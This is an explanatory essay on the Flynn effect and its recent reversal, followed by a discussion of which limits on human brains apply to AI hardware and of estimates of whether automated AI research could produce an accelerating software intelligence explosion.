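Publishers keep resetting the average IQ to 100, so a rise is visible only against an older standard. One way to measure it is to give the same people two tests with norms from different years, where norms are the results of the sample that a publisher used to set the scale. Suppose a group averages 100 on the test with 1980 norms and 109 on the test with 1950 norms. The group is average by the 1980 standard, so the population gained about 9 points in those 30 years.

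In 1984, Flynn applied this method to studies in which Americans had taken two tests, and found that they usually did better on the one with older norms. He calculated that the average score had risen by almost 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or about 3 points a decade. A later meta-analysis of 285 such studies found a gain of 2.3 points a decade, according to Simply Psychology's *The Flynn Effect*.

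Military records provide another measure, because some armies have given the same test to nearly all young men for decades. Suppose 30 percent of conscripts reach a certain score in one year and 80 percent reach it 30 years later. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both years, the average has risen by about 20 IQ points. In *Solving the IQ Puzzle*, Flynn recalls receiving Dutch data in November 1984 that showed enormous gains among males in a single generation. By 1987 he had figures from 14 countries, with gains of 5 to 25 points in a generation. He thought either children had become far brighter than their parents or IQ tests were sometimes poor measures of intelligence.

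Researchers can also ask a new sample the same questions every few years. This is cheap, but the average score can change just because different kinds of people take part.

### A century of uneven gains

Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost 4 million people tested between 1909 and 2013. The size of the gain depended on the kind of test:

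| Kind of test | Example of a task | Gain per decade (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid | Continuing a series of numbers | 4.1 |
| Spatial | Recognising a cube after a rotation | 3.0 |
| Full-scale | A mixture of several kinds | 2.8 |
| Crystallized | Defining words or recalling facts | 2.1 |

The gains also came at very different speeds. Full-scale scores rose fastest between the world wars:

| Period | Gain per decade (IQ points) |
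|---|---|
| 1909 to about 1920 | 0.8 |
| About 1920 to 1935 | 7.2 |
| 1935 to 1947 | 2.1 |
| 1947 to 1976 | 3.0 |
| 1976 to 2013 | 2.3 |

The recent slowdown is clearer in scores for separate abilities. Gains on tests of fluid intelligence fell from 4.3 points a decade to 2.2 after 1985, and gains on tests of crystallized intelligence fell from 3 points a decade to 0.4 after 1987.

Crystallized scores had stalled once before. Between 1937 and 1948 they also rose by only 0.4 points a decade, but they then rose by 3.6 points a decade until 1962, so people had not reached the limit of their abilities in 1948. Pietschnig and Voracek suspect that hunger and stress during the Second World War held scores back, though they did not test this. The slowdown since the 1980s has no such obvious temporary cause, so the earlier recovery is only weak evidence that another will follow.

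### Brothers in Norway

In Norway, gains in scores slowed and then reversed. The economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg studied the military test scores of men born between 1962 and 1991 in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018). Average scores rose up to the men born in 1975, who reached military age in about 1993, and declined among those born later.

Some researchers had blamed declines like this on genes. If parents with lower scores have more children, the average can fall even though no family's average changes. Suppose half of all children come from families that average 110 and half from families that average 90, so the overall average is 100. If the lower-scoring families' share rises to 60 percent, the overall average falls to 98. A rise in immigration could have the same effect by changing which families are in the sample.

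Comparing brothers removes this kind of effect. Full brothers each inherit a random mix of the same parents' genes, so the younger is no more likely than the older to get a worse mix. If younger brothers score lower than their older brothers in the same years that the population's scores fall, the cause must be something that changed over time and affected the brothers differently.

Younger brothers usually score a little lower than older ones, so Bratsberg and Rogeberg had to separate the effect of birth order from the trend. Suppose birth order alone puts the younger brother 2 points behind. If brothers born five years apart differ by only 1 point while scores are rising, the trend has raised the younger brother's score by 1 point, or 0.2 points a year. A 3-point gap while scores are falling would mean the trend has lowered his score by the same amount.

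*Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg, 2019) reports that a first analysis of all the families found scores rising until around 1975 and then declining. But the decline between brothers was much smaller than the decline across the population. The researchers then looked at families whose first two children were boys and corrected for three things: the tendency of a high scorer's brother to be closer to average, changes over time in the usual gap between older and younger brothers, and missing scores, which had become more common among men whose brothers scored low. After these corrections, the trend within families completely matched the trend across families.

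The complete match therefore depends on the corrections, but the rise, the turning point and the fall do not. Bratsberg and Rogeberg also found that men with higher scores had more children than men with lower scores.

New genetic mutations could, in principle, affect brothers differently, because older fathers pass on more of them and a father is always older when his younger son is born. *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* raises later parenthood as a possible contributor to the Scandinavian decline, but also questions whether such mutations substantially affect intelligence. The same age difference existed while scores were rising, so it would not easily explain why they later fell.

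The Norwegian data are strong evidence that the environment caused both the rise and the decline but, as Bratsberg acknowledges, they don't show what changed in it.

### Declines and gains in other countries

Denmark has a similar record. Hegelund and colleagues studied men born between 1940 and 2000 in *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*. A 2026 review, *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, describes their results as gains between the 1940s and the 1980s, then stagnation and some losses in the 1990s. In Finland, conscripts' scores rose from 1988 to 1997 and then fell. The researchers who reported this decline suggested that it happened because people with lower scores were having more children. The comparison of Norwegian brothers makes this explanation less likely, but we can't assume the same is true in Finland without similar data.

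*What Causes the Anti-Flynn Effect?* (2018) analysed IQ declines in several countries and found larger declines in those with high immigration. Those countries may differ in many other ways, and immigration cannot explain why a younger brother scores lower than his older brother.

*Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* (Dworak, Revelle and Condon, 2023) used a free online personality survey that included reasoning questions. ScienceAlert's *Are Americans Actually Getting Dumber?* puts the sample at 394,378 adults, surveyed between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell for verbal reasoning, letter and number series, and matrix reasoning, in which people find the missing piece of a pattern. Scores for rotating three-dimensional objects generally rose from 2011 to 2018. Marginal Revolution's *Uh-oh, reverse Flynn effect edition* (2023) notes that the declines appeared regardless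 of age, education or gender and were steepest among people aged 18 to 22 and those with less education.

These participants chose to visit a website, so they weren't a representative sample. If the site attracted more casual visitors over time, average scores could fall without any change in Americans' abilities. But careless answers from such visitors would probably have lowered the rotation scores too. Northwestern University's *Americans' IQ scores are lower in some areas, higher in one* (2023) warns against reading the result as a decline in mental ability.

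More recent studies also report different trends. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, published in 2024, found a decline in fluid scores. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018.

Scores can rise on some tests and fall on others within a single group. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (2025) followed the scores of Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers. Scores on all twelve subtests rose between 1992 and 2007. Over the longer period from 1992 to 2016, verbal analogies scores fell by 0.3 points a year, while verbal fluency scores rose by about as much. Only 204 people took part, and the reported gain in verbal arithmetic, 2.37 points a year or about 36 points in 15 years, is implausibly large.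 It more likely reflects chance or a change in who took the test.

Gains can be very fast in poorer places. Pietschnig and Voracek cite a study of children in rural Kenya whose scores rose by 25 points between 1984 and 1998, or about 1.8 points a year. In *IQ score gains over 65 years worldwide*, Wongupparaj, Kumari and Morris (2019) compiled 744 samples tested between 1950 and 2014, and they note that gains may depend on the type of country and on people's age.

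### Possible causes of the rise

Better nutrition is a plausible cause because it also made people taller, and growth in height has slowed in rich countries too. Poor nutrition seems to harm fluid reasoning more than knowledge, which fits the larger gains on fluid tests. But if food were the only cause, children should have gained as much as adults, and they gained less. Cleaner surroundings probably helped as well. Pietschnig and Voracek cite an estimate that restrictions on lead in paint and petrol raised American scores by 4 to 5 points from the 1970s onwards.

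Schooling would explain why adults gained more than children. An extra year of education raises scores by about 1 to 5 points. If average schooling grew by six years and each year added 2 points, schooling would account for 12 of the 30 points. But schools mainly teach knowledge, and knowledge scores rose least. Researchers have also found gains among children too young for school.

The evidence that smaller families raised IQ scores is mixed. One calculation for Iowa attributed a gain of 1.4 points a decade to smaller families, because parents with fewer children can give each more attention. Research on Norwegian conscripts also linked part of the rise to a fall in the number of large families. But Pietschnig and Voracek found larger gains where birth rates were higher, at least from 1960 on. The comparison of brothers also shows that family size can explain little of the change in scores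 among Norwegians born since 1962, because brothers grow up in the same family.

People may also have become better at taking tests. On a test with 60 questions and four possible answers to each, someone who knows 30 answers and leaves the rest blank scores 30. Someone with the same knowledge who guesses the rest scores 37.5 on average. Studies in Estonia and the German-speaking countries found that guessing had contributed to the gains, but substantial gains remained after the researchers allowed for it. Guessing also can't explain much of the rise on tests that ask people to define words.

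Small improvements could have reinforced one another. In 2001 William Dickens and Flynn proposed a "social multiplier", in which slightly better thinkers create a more stimulating environment, which makes everyone think a little better, and so on. If an outside improvement raises scores by 2 points and each round of feedback adds half as much as the last, the total is:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4

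This is a feedback loop with diminishing returns, like Walsh's halving series. Scores level off at a gain of 4 points unless conditions improve again. The theory fits the large gains well, but Pietschnig and Voracek found no direct test of it.

Some researchers prefer an explanation that combines several causes. In safer and healthier conditions, people tend to have fewer children, have them later, and put more effort into developing particular abilities. This explanation fits the uneven record of IQ scores partly because it allows different causes to act in different countries, which also makes it hard to test.

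### Whether general intelligence rose

Flynn calculated that the average American of 1900 would have scored 67 by the norms of 2000, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. Most people in 1900 could manage their lives, so the rise can't all be a gain in general intelligence.

To find out how much, researchers need to know whether a test still measures the same thing. A simple model of a test score is:

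score = starting point + loading × ability + chance

The loading measures how strongly the score depends on the ability. A test has measurement invariance if the starting point and the loading are the same for both generations, so that people with equal ability can expect equal scores whenever they were born. A vocabulary test loses this property if its words go out of use, because the starting point falls and young people score lower than equally able people did 40 years ago.

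The model also predicts that a rise in general intelligence, or *g*, will raise subtest scores in proportion to their loadings on *g*. Psychologists infer *g* from the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. If *g* rises by 5 points and nothing else changes, scores on three subtests with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 should rise by 4, 3 and 2 points.

Real gains don't follow this pattern closely. *To g or Not to g?* (2026) examined 1,187 American children who took three versions of the same intelligence test between 1957 and 1999. Scores on the performance subtests, such as arranging blocks, rose more than their loadings on *g* predicted, while the verbal scores rose less. A rise in *g* alone therefore can't explain the gains, although *g* could have risen along with more specific skills.

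Pietschnig and Voracek go further and conclude that the gains were apparently not in *g*. They reason that the largest gains were on fluid tests, which they classify as the least related to *g*, with knowledge tests the most related. But many psychologists have considered a fluid test, Raven's Progressive Matrices, to be one of the best measures of *g*. If those psychologists are right, the same reasoning suggests that the gains were in *g*.

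In the Austrian data from 2005 to 2018, the correlations between subtests weakened as scores rose. This gives some independent support for gains in specific skills. People may have been developing more specialised abilities, which would raise their scores without making them better at everything.

Declines are hard to interpret for the same reason. In Norway, arithmetic and vocabulary scores fell sharply from the mid-1990s. The 2026 Nordic review cites researchers who attribute this to calculators and other digital tools, and to outdated words in the test. It also cites a recent study of measurement invariance in the Norwegian armed forces, which found that changes in the test's properties and more specialised abilities may explain the trend better than a change in intelligence. These explanations are compatible with the results for brothers, since a younger brother would have grown up with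 more digital tools and fewer of the old words.

The German decline is harder to dismiss because the test did have measurement invariance, so German students probably did get worse at the fluid reasoning it measures. But the last of them took the test in 2022, after the pandemic school closures, and other mental abilities may not have declined.

### Average scores and a biological ceiling

If brains had reached a ceiling, scores should have stopped rising, not fallen. Norwegian men born in the late 1980s had much the same genes as those born in 1975, so a biological limit clearly can't explain their lower scores. The timing also fits poorly with a ceiling, because scores peaked in Norway in the 1990s but were still rising in Austria two decades later, although the two countries used different tests.

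A levelling average fits the end of environmental gains at least as well as it fits a biological limit. Suppose poor food and disease hold a population 10 points below its potential. Scores will rise by 10 points as these problems disappear, then stop. People might still gain from better teaching or from drugs not yet invented. The test can also have a ceiling. If many people answer 55 of 60 questions correctly, the average has little room to rise even if their ability improves.

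An average IQ of 100 cannot be near the highest level that ordinary human brains can reach, because many people with such brains already score far above it. Most people in rich countries may now come close to the best score their own genes allow, but the average would still reflect today's mix of genes and today's environment.

The top of the distribution is a better place to look for a ceiling. The encyclopedia article *Flynn effect* describes a comparison of two groups of Spanish children tested 30 years apart. The average rose by 9.7 points, but nearly all of the gain was in the lower half, and the top half barely changed. Danish gains were also larger among low scorers. A biological limit at the top would produce this pattern, but researchers would also expect it if the highest scorers already had good food and schools, or if the test was too easy for them.

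The pattern may not hold everywhere either. *Flynn effect fluid IQ may not generalize all ages or ability levels* (2019), a study of 10,073 American adolescents, questions the usual assumption that gains are the same at every level of ability. Conversable Economist (2019) quotes research on tests of the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of reasoning, in which large losses at the highest stage may accompany gains at the stage below. A ceiling doesn't explain losses at the top any better than it explains losses in the average, because earlier students had already done better.

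### Test scores and the pace of discovery

If the whole bell curve had moved up by 30 points, the share of people above 145 by the old norms would have risen more than a hundredfold, from about 0.13 percent to 16 percent. Research productivity fell in most of the fields that Bloom and colleagues measured, although such an increase might have been expected to speed up discovery enormously. Flynn argued in 1987 that a real gain in intelligence of this size should have brought a cultural renaissance, and that none had occurred.

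This is a good reason to doubt that research ability rose as much as the test scores. It is poor evidence about smaller gains, because the pace of discovery also depends on how many people do research, what tools they have and how hard the remaining problems are. Research productivity might have fallen even faster if scores had stayed at their 1909 level. And if most of the gain was in the lower half of the score distribution, the supply of exceptional researchers may hardly have changed, even if the average person became better at reasoning.

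Signs of faster progress are just as hard to interpret. Pietschnig and Voracek mention that other researchers have cited younger chess champions and growing numbers of patents and scientific articles as evidence of rising intelligence. But young chess players can now train with computers, and there are far more scientists to write articles. The recent declines in scores are too new to help much, since the Norwegians born just after the peak didn't turn 50 until 2026 and many of those born in the lower-scoring years are still mid-career.

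## Which of the brain's limits apply to machines

Any limit on human brains applies to a machine only if the machine shares its cause. Computers have no ion channels that can misfire, and the birth canal doesn't limit their size. But some of the brain's other limits affect machines in a different form, and a few would apply to any mind.

### Neurons and chips

These rough figures compare a human brain with the hardware that runs AI:

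| Property | Human brain | AI hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | 1 to 100 metres per second | about 200 million metres per second in optical fibre |
| Switching speed | at most a few hundred pulses per second | about 2 billion cycles per second |
| Size | about 1,400 cubic centimetres | many buildings |
| Power | 15 to 20 watts | about 1,000 watts for one large chip |
| Time to produce another | about 20 years, with education | minutes to copy the software |

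A signal in a small myelinated axon takes about 10 milliseconds to cross a brain. In that time, a signal in an optical fibre travels 2,000 kilometres, so a signal could cross a very large computer at least as quickly as it crosses a brain.

Faster switching allows longer chains of reasoning. A neuron takes roughly 5 milliseconds to respond to its inputs, so a brain can complete only about 100 steps in sequence in half a second. A chip can run a billion cycles in the same time. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, counts this speed among the advantages AI would have over human programmers. But the chip's lead is smaller than the ratio suggests, because a neuron combines thousands of inputs before it fires, which is far more work than a transistor does when it switches.

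Machines also face much looser limits on size and power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, as the largest in November 2026. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, as much power as 52 to 69 million human brains use. Epoch AI expects estimates like this to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. The comparison shows that a machine's designers can use far more energy than evolution could, though it doesn't mean the site is as capable as 52 million people.

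Machines differ most from people in that they can be copied. A fast network link, at 100 gigabits per second, can transfer a one-terabyte model in 80 seconds. The copy has everything the original learned, so it needs no training of its own, whereas every child has to start again. But each copy needs its own chips to run at the same time as the original.

Engineers can also redesign a machine from scratch. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, notes that natural selection never produced animals with steel bones or wheels, because no series of small useful changes leads to them. Engineers don't need such a series to build steel skyscrapers or cars with wheels.

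Being able to redesign a machine does not guarantee that it will keep improving. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs run faster. If someone applies it to its own code, it might become 20 percent faster the first time and 3 percent faster the second, then stop improving, for a total gain of about 24 percent. A designer also has to be able to tell whether a new version is more intelligent. If one version plays better chess and another better poker, it is unclear which is more intelligent, and nobody has a reliable test for intelligence well above the human level.

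### Limits that return in another form

Distance matters more for faster chips because more cycles pass while a signal travels. In one cycle of a 2-gigahertz chip, a signal in an optical fibre travels only 10 centimetres, about the width of a brain. Crossing a data centre a kilometre wide takes 5 microseconds, or 10,000 cycles, not counting delays from network equipment. A signal crosses a brain in only about two of a neuron's 5-millisecond steps, so crossing the data centre takes thousands of times as many steps. Engineers reduce the problem by giving each chip a lot of work to do between messages, but this suits some programs better than others.

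Packing the chips closer together would shorten the delays but make the chips harder to cool. If a solid block of circuits doubles in every dimension, it produces eight times as much heat but has only four times as much surface to release it. The brain avoids this problem with blood vessels that run through its whole volume, but they take up space. A large AI chip produces about 1,000 watts from a piece of silicon smaller than a playing card, so data centres increasingly use liquid cooling.

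Most chips have to fetch data from separate memory, a limit that brains largely avoid because synapses both store information and help process it. Nvidia's B200 chip has up to 192 gigabytes of memory and can read about 8 terabytes a second, so reading all of it once takes about 24 milliseconds. A model that filled this memory and used all of it for every word could produce only about 42 words a second for one user, no matter how fast the chip did arithmetic. Developers can serve many users with each reading, which raises the total output but not the speed for any one user. Three companies make nearly all of this fast memory, so a shortage can also limit how many chips anyone can build.

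Electricity limits how fast AI data centers can grow more than how large they can get. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, more than twice the capacity of New Carlisle in November 2026. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Quartz (2026) reports that planned projects could add more than 20 gigawatts of capacity worldwide, about 19 times that of New Carlisle, but that it is an open question whether there will be enough wires, transformers and generation to supply them. Companies can build all three, but this takes longer than developing software.

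### Limits on any mind

Some knowledge comes only from experiments, and many experiments take a fixed time. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, however intelligent the researchers are. Better researchers could, however, run fewer trials by choosing more promising drugs.

The amount of data also matters. Suppose a drug cures about half the patients who take it. After a trial with 100 patients, the estimated cure rate is typically off by about 5 percentage points. Halving the error takes 400 patients. An intelligent statistician can avoid mistakes and use other evidence, but no one can calculate the results for patients who never took the drug.

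Yampolskiy describes a proof by Matt Mahoney that implies a similar limit for a program that improves itself without outside information. Anyone who has the original program and knows how many rounds of improvement it went through can recreate the latest version by rerunning the process. The number one million takes about 20 bits to write down, so after a million rounds the program contains at most about 20 bits of information that the original did not.

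However, information in this sense is very different from ability. The rules of Go fit on a page, and good play follows from them, but working it out takes an enormous amount of computation. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with little more than the rules and, as MIRI recounts, was far better than any person after three days of playing against itself. This worked because the program could play out each game and determine who won. Nobody can test a new drug this way without an accurate simulation of the human body.

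Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, which limits prediction even when the laws that govern the system are known. Suppose a forecaster measures the temperature to within 0.01 degrees, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 10 degrees. That thousandfold growth takes about ten doublings, or 20 days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would add only another 20 days. Real weather is harder to predict because errors on small scales grow faster, and meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks. But people can sometimes manage without a forecast, for example by building a house with heating when they can't predict next month's weather.

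Other problems are predictable but too large. If a problem has n yes-or-no choices, there are 2^n combinations. A computer that can check every combination for 50 choices in a day would need to be about a thousand times faster to handle 60 in the same time, and a million times faster to handle 70. Most computer scientists believe that for some problems no method is always much better than this kind of search, but nobody has proved it.

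Yampolskiy concludes that people and machines will only ever solve such problems approximately, and that better solutions will come from more hardware rather than higher intelligence. The second claim is too strong, because better methods can find much better approximate solutions on the same hardware, and the hardest cases may be rare in practice. In the planning problem Kurzweil described, better algorithms contributed far more than faster processors.

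### Ord's six ceilings

Ord lists several levels at which a self-improving system might stop. Starting with the earliest, they are:

1. The starting system may have weaknesses that stop it from improving any further.
2. The available training data may leave out skills that people cannot put into words, or knowledge that depends on a particular situation.
3. The best possible neural network may be less intelligent than some other kind of program using the same computing power.
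4. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
5. The best possible hardware and software would still have limited matter and energy.
6. Even a perfect reasoner could not know or do everything.

Growth stops at the lowest of these ceilings that applies. Suppose that, on a scale where people are at 100, the starting system's weaknesses would stop it at 150, the training data at 400, neural networks at 2,000 and silicon at 50,000. Better chips would not help until someone fixed the starting system, and fixing it would raise the ceiling only to 400. The first four ceilings are pseudo-maxima, because a different kind of system could pass them.

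The fifth is much higher but would still end exponential growth. The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy. If a civilisation spread outwards at a constant speed, the resources it had reached would grow with the cube of the time since it set out, so each doubling would need a 26 percent increase in the total time. After 1,000 years the next doubling would take 260 years, and after 10,000 years it would take 2,600.

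Writers who expect an intelligence explosion sometimes assume that it would end only at the sixth ceiling. Yampolskiy, for instance, suggests that if intelligence has an upper limit, self-improving systems will all converge on much the same design as they approach it, though he allows several exceptions. Ord's list gives another reason to doubt this convergence, because systems that start with different designs or data could stop at very different levels.

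The existence of a ceiling also doesn't show whether machine intelligence would be safe or important unless we know how high the ceiling is. Yudkowsky compares machine intelligence to a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but would still kill anyone nearby.

### Chollet's argument about environment and culture

François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software for building neural networks, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible because intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. In his view, improving the brain alone can therefore have only a limited effect. Yudkowsky quoted the essay and answered it point by point in a reply for MIRI.

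Chollet begins by denying that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method does better than chance on average across all possible problems. He also argues that a human brain is specialised for being human and might not survive more than a few days in the body of an octopus.

Yudkowsky replies that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds without any patterns, and that people do not live in one. He illustrates this with a simple rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at:

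(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Consider a rule that predicts coin tosses from the number of heads and tails so far. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it puts the chance of heads at about two thirds. The rule can learn any bias, and if the coin is fair, it does only slightly worse than a rule that assumes a fair coin. But if the tosses repeat the pattern HTTHTT, the rule learns only that a third of them are heads, whereas a person notices the pattern and predicts each toss. Some methods are therefore more general than others in a world with patterns. People can also drive cars and have walked on the Moon, although they did not evolve to do either.

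Chollet's second point is that people with exceptionally high IQs do not have exceptional power over the world. Yudkowsky answers that the differences between people are too small to show what a much better mind could do, just as the smartest chimpanzee's abilities would not show whether people can build rockets. Albert Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster. Einstein also could not have had a complex new ability that other people lack. If such an ability needed ten genes, each carried by only half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too rare for evolution to build on.

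The reply is convincing on both points, but Chollet's remaining argument is stronger. He says most human problem-solving ability lies in books, tools and institutions, and that children who grow up without human culture do not develop normal human intelligence. No individual could build an AI alone, so he sees no reason to expect that a single AI could build a better one. In his view, civilisation already improves itself, at a roughly steady pace.

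Yudkowsky points to AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go without studying any human games. He sees no sharp difference between learning Go and learning to reason or do science. But they differ in at least one large way, because a program doing science can't determine the result of every attempt by itself, as it can in Go. He also broadly accepts that science has advanced at a steady rate in recent decades, but blames human bureaucracy. He gives no evidence for this in the reply, and harder problems could also explain the steady rate.

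Language models have since given each side some support. They learn mostly from text that people wrote, so they depend on human culture much as Chollet would expect. But training one takes months, not decades, and developers can then copy it. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that human writing is unlikely to take AI beyond the human level. Human writing may still take AI to the expert level in many fields at once, which no person achieves.

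### What more intelligence can achieve

A limit on what intelligence can achieve does not show that intelligence itself has a limit. Anyone who has mastered noughts and crosses can draw against every opponent, so even a far more intelligent player cannot beat them. A perfect chess player who starts without a queen should lose to a strong opponent.

Conversely, abilities can grow while intelligence stays the same. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", a wider ability to solve problems that includes the use of tools. A surgeon today can cure patients whom an equally intelligent surgeon in 1800 could not.

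Slow steps often limit what intelligence can achieve. Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks relies on this, as does Chollet's in the AI Podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*. Suppose a project takes 12 months, half for design and half for construction. Even if design took no time, the project would still take 6 months, making it only twice as fast. Most of that gain comes from the first speedups. Making design ten times faster cuts the total to 6.6 months, and making it a hundred times faster saves only about another two weeks.

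The size of the slow part therefore matters a great deal. Yudkowsky guesses in MIRI's reply that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but could not speed up other sciences' experiments, progress in AI might be 50 times faster. By the same arithmetic, that would require only about 2 percent of the work to stay at its old speed. If the share were 20 percent, progress could be at most five times faster.

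The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu apply a similar idea to the whole economy. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide production into a physical part, which needs bodies, machines or people in the same place, and an intelligence part, which people or AI can do remotely. Output is:

Y = (τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

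Here P is the output of the physical part, I is the output of the intelligence part, and τ is the weight on the physical part. The exponent ρ determines how easily P and I can replace each other. If ρ is negative, the two are complements, so each is of limited use without enough of the other. As I grows without limit, I^ρ then shrinks to zero, and output approaches a ceiling of τ^(1/ρ) × P. If ρ is positive, intelligence can replace physical inputs, and there is no ceiling.

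With P fixed at 1 and τ at 0.5, output is:

| Intelligence I | Output if ρ = −1 | Output if ρ = −0.1 | Output if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 7.7 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 1,024 | unlimited |

The column for ρ = −1 gives the same results as the project that is half design and half construction. The column for ρ = −0.1 also has a ceiling, but it is more than 500 times higher. So intelligence and physical inputs can be complements without the returns to intelligence running out soon.

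Kording and Marinescu take their value of ρ from estimates of how easily manufacturers replace workers with machines, which may be a poor guide to AI. In *Intelligence saturation*, a plain-language account of the model, Kording says that everything depends on how easily the two parts can replace each other, and that nobody is measuring this. He explains saturation with the example of a baseball player, whose arm can move only so fast however well his brain predicts the ball.

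The model also allows for diminishing returns in producing intelligence itself. For example, it might take four times as much computing power to double I. This would slow the growth of intelligence without stopping it, whereas a negative ρ limits what the intelligence is worth even if it grows forever.

Kording and Marinescu cite several kinds of evidence for saturation. Among the highest-paid 3 percent of workers in one study, cognitive ability fell slightly as earnings rose. Computers and communications technology never added more than about 1 percentage point a year to economic growth. In late 2024, Americans reported that generative AI saved them 1.4 percent of their working time on average. These findings fit the model, but they are weak evidence about much greater intelligence. Earnings depend on many things besides what a person can achieve, and the range of human intelligence is narrow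 compared with that of the machines under discussion. The figure for time saved comes from early chatbots that many workers did not use.

Their strongest argument is that physical inputs grow slowly. They report that the price of AI for a given task halves roughly every six months, while the price of industrial robots fell about fivefold between 1995 and 2025, halving about every 13 years. The US capital stock grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024. If ρ is negative and all physical inputs grew at that rate, the ceiling on output would double about every 21 years, however fast AI improved.

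But intelligence could help raise that ceiling. A reader of Kording's post objected that poor software, not their bodies, may be the main thing holding robots back. If so, better AI would immediately make existing robots more useful, and those robots could build more robots. Yudkowsky goes further, imagining an AI that designs proteins well enough to build its own microscopic machinery, with little need for the human economy. Nobody has shown that this is possible, and in the meantime factories, mines and power stations would still take time to build.

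## Whether AI research is meeting diminishing returns

AI companies can improve their software without waiting for new chip factories, because better software can run on the chips they already have. Researchers use the term "software intelligence explosion" for a scenario in which AI systems take over the research and progress keeps speeding up on a fixed stock of chips.

AI research meets diminishing returns in the ordinary sense, because companies have kept up the pace of progress only by adding researchers and computing power every year. An intelligence explosion would still be possible if the returns ratio r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input, stayed above 1 and nothing else held the research back.

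### Estimates of r for AI software

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input over the same years. They usually measure efficiency by how little computing power a program needs to reach a fixed score, and research input by the number of researchers.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected estimates from several fields in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI had made all but the last of them:

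| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | 4 |

These figures are rough. Epoch AI's range for image recognition runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general comes from dividing the typical improvement in algorithms, 28 percent a year, by growth of about 7 percent a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates.

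Eth and Davidson thought the estimates left out much of the progress in AI. Developers also improve models after the main stage of training and make them run faster, and these gains multiply those from more efficient training. Including these improvements might double the estimate of r. Counting new abilities, which efficiency figures largely miss, might double it again. Eth and Davidson's best guess was therefore an r of about 1 to 4.

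They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because researchers in the past had more computing power for experiments every year. Each increase in scale may also have opened up easy discoveries that worked only at that scale, and these would run out if the scale stopped growing. Before this last adjustment, the forecast was that progress would accelerate. With it, acceleration is uncertain, and the size of the adjustment is itself a judgement that hasn't been measured.

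In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated r at about 1.9 for language models (range 1.1 to 3.2) and about 1.3 for computer vision (range 0.7 to 2.1). Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation.

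A small change in the data can reverse the conclusion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, which is 1.33 doublings. For research input he uses the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings:

r = 1.33 / 1.24 = 1.07

He considers any growth in research input from 1.9-fold to 3.2-fold a year plausible. The table shows what would happen at each end of that range if AI systems took over all the research and the first doubling of efficiency took one month:

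| Yearly growth in research input | r | Each doubling takes | First thousandfold gain | Next thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 1.44 | 19 percent less time than the last | 4.6 months | 17 days |
| 2.4-fold | 1.07 | 4 percent less time | 8 months | 5 months |
| 3.2-fold | 0.80 | 19 percent more time | 25 months | 12 years |

The faster research input grew in the past, the less explosive the forecast is, because the same progress took more work. Even with r at 0.80, efficiency would rise a thousandfold in about two years. Progress that slows after automation could therefore look like an explosion at first.

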